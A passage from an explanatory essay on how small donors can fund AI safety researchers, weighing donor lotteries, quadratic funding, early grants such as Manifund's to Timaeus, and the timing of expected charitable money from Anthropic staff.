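At least one lottery paid for independent AI safety research. Steve Byrnes, a physicist in Boston, had been studying AI safety in the time left over from his job and children. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, used lottery money to fund him for a full year to research how the human brain works and what that implies for advanced AI. Byrnes describes the offer as coming "out of the blue". He moved from spare-time to full-time research when the money arrived, whereas the grants to Long, Bloom and Lin supported work already under way. Barnes had also funded at least one other researcher, according to a reply to the announcement.

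This is a good example of what a lottery can do, but it is only one case. Barnes already knew the field, and a winner from outside it might not have heard of Byrnes.

Giving What We Can ran its last lottery in January 2025. It reports that 21 donors paid $108,577.65 towards a pot of $200,000, so the benefactor held about 46% of the tickets. An anonymous donor won. In April, the organisation announced that it would retire the lottery to concentrate on its giving pledge. By then it had run 16 lotteries, with total winnings of $4.7 million, according to its *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025).

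Giving What We Can was talking to EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism about a possible handover. But when someone asked that December about a 2025 lottery, they were told that Giving What We Can would not run one and that donors could perhaps organise their own. EA Funds didn't mention a lottery when it launched its new fund in August 2026.

Thirty donors could try to run their own lottery, since Christiano needed only a few hours. They would have to find a charity or a trusted person with a donor-advised fund to hold the money. They should ask beforehand whether the winner could support an individual. In Giving What We Can's lotteries, the charities holding the money had the final say. They expected to pay registered nonprofits and considered anything else case by case, so they might have refused a grant to a researcher without a fiscal sponsor.

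### Is a random winner a good judge?

An anonymous critic objected in *Donor Lotteries Aren't Worth the Effort* (2025) that lotteries assume anyone can evaluate grants well. EA Funds picks its evaluators for their ability, and they learn from one round to the next, whereas a lottery picks someone new each time. The critic also thought EA Funds had a better record of publishing its reasons.

A winner who agrees that a fund would choose better can give it the pot, and will have lost only a little time. The main risk is that the winner knows less than the fund's managers and doesn't realise it. Donors should therefore ask themselves before entering what they would do if they won. Those who would pass the money to a fund may as well give to that fund directly.

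In *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, Jeff Kaufman (2022), a donor with years of experience, recalled having enough money to justify careful research but not doing much of it. The research he did never changed his mind, and he gave to the same places as he would have with less money. So a larger pot does not guarantee more careful research. Kaufman also pointed out that far more people worked full-time on allocating such donations in 2022 than when Shulman proposed lotteries.

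Christiano replied that most entrants should still work out where they would have given, and perhaps give about 10% of their money there directly. A donor with $1,000 would give $100 directly and enter the lottery with $900. This keeps donors thinking about where to give, but the lottery then saves them less time.

### Matching with quadratic funding

Quadratic funding lets small donors decide where a sponsor's money goes. Under the formula that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, a project with *n* donors should receive:

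total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here *c₁* is the first donor's gift, *c₂* is the second's, and so on. The sponsor pays whatever part of the total the gifts don't cover. If one person gives $3,000, the total is $3,000 and the sponsor adds nothing. If thirty people give $100 each, each square root is 10, the sum is 300, and the total is 300², or $90,000. Wide support therefore counts for much more than large gifts.

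Sponsors rarely have enough money to pay the full matches the formula gives, so they usually reduce them all by the same proportion. Suppose a sponsor has $30,000 and three researchers have each raised $3,000.

| Researcher | Gifts | Match under the full formula | Match from the $30,000 pool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of $100 | $87,000 | $22,895 | $25,895 |
| B | 1 of $3,000 | $0 | $0 | $3,000 |
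| C | 10 of $300 | $27,000 | $7,105 | $10,105 |

If each researcher needs $30,000 to leave a job, nobody can start, even though the pool has paid out everything. The formula divides money according to support, regardless of thresholds. A sponsor could fix this by funding projects in order, each up to its minimum, but that would no longer be quadratic funding.

Another $100 from a new donor would increase A's total by $455. Of that, $355 would come out of C's match. The donor would have a lot of influence over how the matching money is divided, but would add only $100 to research as a whole.

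The formula also rewards cheating. If B's donor splits the $3,000 into thirty gifts of $100 under different names, B qualifies for the same match as A. The organiser therefore has to check identities, which takes time and puts off people who prefer to give anonymously. A researcher with many friends online can also get a larger match than a little-known one with a stronger plan.

Manifund lists quadratic funding, combined with small sums it handed out, among the methods it has tried, but the list doesn't include results. Lightcone Commons has moved away from special rules for matching, and its evaluators treat a matching pledge as one more piece of evidence about whether a grant is worthwhile.

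### Do the people who choose think like the large funders?

A small donor may want to support work that large funders overlook. Letting an established grantmaker decide could defeat that purpose, because the same people have roles in many grantmaking programs. Parikh led LTFF, runs the ARM Fund, advises the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons. Three Manifund regrantors were also the first reviewers for grantmaking.ai. Aidan O'Gara, one of the 2025 regrantors, makes grants at Longview.

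Funders with similar judgement tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a large funder wrongly turns down 30% of good researchers. If a second fund makes errors just as often but independently, only 9% will be turned down by both, so the second fund will support most of those the first one missed. It will support none of them if its opinions are exactly the same as the first funder's. Mowshowitz expects new donors to give a lot of money through cautious organisations that "make correlated mistakes" and miss small or strange projects.

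Close ties can also bias decisions. LTFF arranged for Lightcone Commons to waive its fees on the money it transferred, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader of the announcement replied that the choice of grantees posed a greater risk, since many were likely to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought this was unavoidable in such a small field, and acceptable if everyone acknowledged it.

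But people who think alike don't always fund the same projects. O'Gara's employer, Longview, rarely considers grants below $200,000, while a Manifund budget let him make much smaller ones, including some that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. If a large funder would approve of a $30,000 project but has no time to assess it, a small fund with the same views can still make the difference. The large funder's opinion is then a reason to support the project, and displacement is low.

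Donors who choose for themselves don't necessarily choose independently either, since those who read the same forums and newsletters will probably hear of the same people. EA Funds accepts that some well-connected donors can find better opportunities than a fund can, but doesn't expect most donors to.

The objection is strongest for donors who disagree with the field's main grantmakers about which research matters. A donor who thinks theory is badly neglected shouldn't give to a fund whose managers think otherwise, however efficiently they run it. A lottery suits such a donor better, because the winner chooses where the money goes. Regranting could work too, since Manifund lets donors nominate their own regrantor. It looks for $50,000, which fifty donors could raise by giving $1,000 each, but they would first have to find each other.

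## When can a small donor do better than a large funder?

A donor with $1,000 may do better than a large funder by supporting a good researcher the funder has overlooked, paying months before the funder is ready, or giving when money is unusually scarce. But the donor has less money to give and rarely has as much time to check applicants.

### Knowing someone the funders don't

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) advised donors to give where they have local knowledge. If a project's merits are obvious from an application, a large funder has probably funded it already. If it is still unfunded, others may have looked at it and found a fault. A donor who knows why it is unfunded is in a better position, and Mowshowitz calls the gift "a great trade" if the only reason is that others haven't heard of the researcher.

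For example, Joel Becker was better placed than a stranger reading an application to see what a grant to Rob Long might achieve. He knew that Long was a leading expert on AI consciousness with contacts at the top AI companies. Long was thinking of asking for only a desk, access to models and very little engineering help, and wasn't sure whether to ask even for that. Manifund reports that Becker found this "preposterous" and that he paid for five weeks of Long's time. Long's organisation, Eleos AI, has since raised more than $2 million and carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of a leading AI model.

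Large funders have little time to evaluate small grants. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Over 2,000 working hours, that is $15,000 an hour, so a $30,000 grant would get two hours. At $100 million a year, which the job advertisement calls plausible, it would get 36 minutes. A small donor who has worked with the researcher for a year knows things that a grantmaker couldn't find out in two hours.

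The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on the most important bets (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Staff time is the team's main constraint.

A funder may also understand an approach and still reject it. By early 2025, for example, Good Ventures had stopped paying for work on whether AI systems can be sentient. Coefficient Giving has estimated that projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety, because Good Ventures is not well placed to fund them. But Coefficient Giving's staff have already checked those projects, and a small donor who finds a project alone doesn't have that assurance.

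Donors who know a researcher well can also attach fewer conditions to a gift. Mowshowitz argues that repeated grant applications distract people and push them towards work that is easy to explain, and recommends that donors give unconditional grants to people they trust. Anonymous supporters fund Mowshowitz's own writing on these terms. A small donor can give $1,000 without asking for a report, though that is too little to free anyone from money worries for a year.

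### How much should a rejection count?

Often the researcher has already applied for funding elsewhere and been turned down. Suppose 30% of applicants are good enough to fund, and a fund approves 70% of those and 20% of the rest. It then approves 35% of all applicants, close to the Long-Term Future Fund's 37%. Only 14% of the applicants it refuses are good enough to fund.

The donor may have evidence that the fund lacked. The table shows how much difference this makes, depending on how much more likely that evidence is if the researcher is good than if they are not.

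| What the donor knows | Chance that the researcher is good |
|---|---|
| Only that the person applied | 30% |
| The fund refused after judging the proposal | 14% |
| The same, plus evidence twice as likely for a good researcher | 24% |
| The same, plus evidence eight times as likely | 56% |
| Evidence eight times as likely, and no fund has judged the proposal | 77% |

A donor who has watched the researcher finish a difficult project might have strong evidence of the researcher's ability. Enjoying their company is very weak evidence, since many people who do poor research are good company. If the fund has already spoken to the researcher's former supervisor, the donor shouldn't count the supervisor's praise again.

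Funding people one knows can also strain relationships. According to Mowshowitz, Jaan Tallinn set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely to avoid making grant decisions himself, so that he wouldn't have to wonder whether everyone he met was after money. Someone who gives $1,000 a year will have less of this trouble, but may still find it hard to refuse a friend who asks for money.

### When one optimist is enough

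Even if each donor judges carefully, a group of donors can fund too many bad projects. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider situations in which any one of several people can go ahead alone. Everyone wants what is best for the group, but each person's estimate of the value contains some random error. The most optimistic person decides the outcome, so the group goes ahead too often. If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking a harmful project is good, then:

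chance that someone goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a project's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates of it have a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of thinking the project is good. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. Bostrom and colleagues also give the case of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

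Small donors have some protection against funding a harmful project because they usually can't fund one alone. Suppose sixty donors each have an independent 16% chance of giving $1,000 to such a project. If it needs $30,000, the chance that at least thirty of them give is about one in a billion. But if it needs only $3,000, it will almost certainly get the money. The protection is also weaker when donors copy one another.

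For most safety research, the worst outcome is wasted money and time. Some projects could do more damage, for instance by helping companies build powerful AI sooner. In a 2023 proposal on Manifund, the interpretability team that became Timaeus acknowledged this risk in its own work. The team thought the risk was low for the next year but was less sure about later, and its proposal included a fellowship to assess the risk.

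Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If that isn't practical, each person should set a higher standard for acting. In a version of their model where good and bad projects are equally common, a person acting alone should go ahead if their estimate is above zero. With two people the best cutoff is 0.54, and with four it is 1. A donor can apply the same idea by asking whether a proposal would still seem worth funding if everyone else who read it had said no.

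The curse also applies in reverse when any one person can block a project. If small donors supported only researchers whom a particular fund had approved, one mistaken refusal could end someone's work. It is better for donors to ask why the fund refused. A donor with better information can reasonably disagree if the fund's staff thought the plan was unlikely to succeed, but should be much more reluctant to fund it if they thought it was dangerous.

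### Paying first: the case of Timaeus

A donor may also do well by giving before larger funders do. Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, which began as a planned six-month project on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The table shows Timaeus's main grants, as listed in Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026).

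| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,000 |
| Later in autumn 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $455,000 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $2 million and $1.5 million |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $160 million |

In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving is the funder's largest for AI safety so far.

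Manifund asked what the first gifts to Timaeus would be worth if it had been a startup and the donors had owned shares. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times the amount Timaeus raised that year. At that multiple, the $143,000 grant would be worth $7.6 million. This is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting, so Manifund concludes that this one grant paid for the entire programme.

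### Did one grant repay the whole programme?

Manifund chose this case after seeing how it turned out. It had an AI system rank its past grants and used the ranking to help pick its "top hits". Manifund defends this by saying that most of the value comes from a few grants, so a few successes can prove the programme's worth. That is a reasonable way to judge the programme's past. If the Timaeus grant alone did more good than $5.2 million would have done elsewhere, the programme was worthwhile even if every other grant failed. But a few successes are weak evidence about future regrantors, because when many people make risky grants, some will succeed spectacularly through luck.

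The $7.6 million also measures how much money was raised, not how much good it did. Resolution's large grant shows that Coefficient Giving thinks highly of the team, but most of the research the grant pays for is still to come.

The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs. If only the other $108 million counts, the early gifts are worth $5.15 million, slightly less than the programme cost.

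Manifund's calculation also leaves out dilution. When a startup sells new shares, its early investors own a smaller part of it. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the early donors' stake would be worth $3.9 million instead of $7.6 million. On the other hand, Manifund thinks about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. Crediting Timaeus with half the grant would raise the stake's value to $19 million before dilution.

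A bigger problem is that another funder might have supported Timaeus anyway. The team had no other money when it applied to Manifund, but it had already sent similar requests to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and to Lightspeed, another grant programme. SFF made its grant within months. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, said Manifund's early support let the team start "months earlier than we otherwise would have". Manifund also thinks that public comments by two of the regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, probably helped Timaeus raise money from SFF. The regrantors can fairly take credit for the earlier start and perhaps for some influence on SFF, but Timaeus would probably have existed without them.

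Later donors on Manifund mattered less. In 2024 Timaeus asked for $670,000 for four projects and received $80,680. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports that funders including the UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied the rest of the money Timaeus needed to keep going. Timaeus dropped one of the projects and never built the tool planned for another, and ideas from the other two went into papers.

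An earlier start can still be valuable. Suppose the researcher's $30,000 project would do 300,000 units of good if it started now, and each month of delay makes the work 3% less useful. A fund would pay for it in three months. If small donors pay now, they save the 27,000 units that the delay would have lost. They also free $30,000 of the fund's money, which does 240,000 units of good at 8 units per dollar. Their gift therefore does 267,000 units of good, or 8.9 per dollar. It would do 8 per dollar if it saved no time, and 10 if nobody else would have paid.

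A reader of Manifund's article suggested that large funders repay whoever funded a project first. A small funder could then give $50,000 straight away and get it back from a later $500,000 grant. Donors could reuse the money and would no longer need to avoid projects that a large funder might like. Lightcone Commons already repays its own early grantmakers this way, but not outside donors.

Mowshowitz thinks donors can worry too much about who else would pay. If they give only when a project would otherwise collapse, they reward organisations that put their best work at risk and punish those that manage money carefully. By that standard, Johnny Lin would have looked less deserving because he was willing to pay Neuronpedia's bills himself. Mowshowitz therefore wants donors to give partly in recognition of past work. One donor's habits won't change how researchers behave, but if most donors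 gave only as a last resort, researchers would learn to hide their savings.

A small donor should also be careful about copying the Timaeus regrantors, who had larger budgets and knew the field well. A $1,000 gift would have been less than 1% of that first round. If one early grant in a hundred succeeds on this scale, someone who makes one such gift a year for twenty years has only an 18% chance of backing a success, even though the average return may be excellent.

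### Giving before AI company staff can

Jeff Kaufman normally gives half of his income. In December 2025, he considered using some of his savings to give more, because many Anthropic employees shared his views on charity and might soon be rich. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) imagined that other people would give his favourite charity $1 million that year and $10 million the next. He compared two plans for giving his own $200,000.

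| Plan | Charity's total this year | Charity's total next year |
|---|---|---|
| Give $100,000 each year | $1.1 million | $10.1 million |
| Give all $200,000 this year | $1.2 million | $10 million |

Moving the second $100,000 forward increases this year's funding by 9%, while leaving it until next year increases that year's funding by only 1%. If each 1% increase does as much good in either year, the $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year. Kaufman also noted that organisations take time to grow, so early money can help them prepare to use later money well. He regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

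He acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, that it could take a long time to go public, and that its staff might prefer other causes. The prediction market he cited had a median date of June 2027 for the public share sale, but Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation about five times the $300 billion he had mentioned.

But large funders can also spend sooner. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It increased its spending partly because it expected new donors, and it agrees with Kaufman that money now is worth more than money in two years. The more it spends now, the less extra funding matters this year. If a charity's funding only doubles next year instead of growing tenfold, a gift now does about twice as much good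 as one a year later.

Kaufman's arithmetic applies to an organisation that can use any amount. For someone who needs at least $30,000 to leave a job, when the new money will arrive and whether anyone will pay for the work until then matter more.

### How much have Anthropic and its staff pledged?

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The table shows what the main charitable pledges would be worth at that price, calculated from figures in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Some of those figures are estimates by the news site TechCrunch.

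| Source | Approximate value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company fund holding 5% of the shares | $70 billion | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by staff | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company match for staff pledges | $46 billion | Depends on the staff pledges |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

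Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge to charity, adding three for each share from a longer-serving employee and one for each share from a newer employee. A longer-serving employee who gives $1,000 in shares can therefore direct $4,000 to charity, while outside donors can't get this match. About half of the staff take part.

Most Anthropic shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, until 17 May 2027, though the restriction could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees can't even give away most of their shares until the spring. The founders may have to wait up to a year for some of theirs.

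The founders' pledges are also not legally binding. In its filing with US regulators, Anthropic describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Their value changes with the share price. In October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the same pledge using the latest private share price. A fall in that price could reduce the pledge's value just as quickly.

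### A researcher who runs out of money this winter

If a researcher's grant ends on 31 December 2026, keeping them working until 17 May would cost about $22,500 at $5,000 a month. If a fund needs another two months to receive the new money and choose its grants, the total rises to $32,500. Supporting the researcher until money from Anthropic's staff reaches them would therefore cost more than the whole $30,000 project in the earlier examples, and thirty small donors would still have to find one another to pay for it.

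A small donor can do more if the researcher is waiting for a decision that will come sooner. If the Transformative AI Fund expects to reply in mid-February, the researcher needs about $7,500 to last until then. If they have $6,500 in savings, another $1,000 could spare them from taking a job in January. The gift would pay for some weeks of work even if the fund rejects the application. The donor should first check whether the researcher has applied to BlueDot, which may be able to pay the whole amount in time.

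Some Anthropic employees may be able to help now with cash from their salaries or earlier share sales. But a researcher shouldn't turn down a job because of money that other people hope to give in the spring.

### Why more money may not reach individuals

Even after the restrictions end, someone has to choose the grants. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit connects donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A funder short of staff can save time by making larger grants. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution could have funded more than 5,300 grants of $30,000. One person working full time and spending two hours on each would have needed more than five years to choose them. Resolution got its grant six weeks after the first conversation.

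The new donors may not want to choose researchers themselves either. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* reports, from conversations with Anthropic employees, that most would rather find a fund manager they trust than assess individual charities. Coefficient Giving already asks outside donors to join its funds, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Others will give through donor-advised funds, which have no annual minimum payout and mostly pay established charities. Some of the money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare.

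New money will also change the cost of funding independent research. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic rates. Some people who now live on grants will take jobs there and no longer need small donors. For the rest, staying independent will mean giving up a larger salary, so $30,000 may no longer be enough to persuade them to do it.

Some money will still reach individuals. Resolution plans to use a small part of its grant to fund outside research, and Manifund hopes that AI company employees will pay for their own regranting budgets. As these sources grow, a small donor's gift is more likely to replace money that someone else would have given. This is less likely for researchers whom AI company staff would be slow to support, such as critics of Anthropic, and for those who don't want its employees' money because it could make their work look less independent.

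### Should small donors pay for advocacy instead?

Some people in the field think small donors should fund political advocacy instead of research. They argue that technical research reduces risk only if companies use the results, and that laws can require companies to use them. The AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the US government in 2025, while the largest AI safety lobbying group spent $310,000. US charities can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. Other nonprofits can lobby freely, but gifts to them aren't tax-deductible, and many large foundations can't or won't fund them.

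Individuals don't have these restrictions. US law does limit each person to giving a candidate for Congress $7,000 across a primary and general election, so a rich donor can't directly replace many small ones. But rich donors can spend unlimited amounts through independent groups.

There are good reasons to doubt that small donors should favor advocacy. Lawmakers need research to know which safety measures to require, and outsiders find it hard to tell which lobbyists are effective. Some advocacy is already well funded. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Some groups also don't want small gifts, including ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI and has been accepting only donations of $100,000 or more.

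Mowshowitz particularly values organisations that influence government and company policy, but tells donors not to fund any whose policies they think are bad. A donor who knows a promising researcher well but has no special knowledge of politics probably has a better chance of outdoing the large funders by supporting that researcher.
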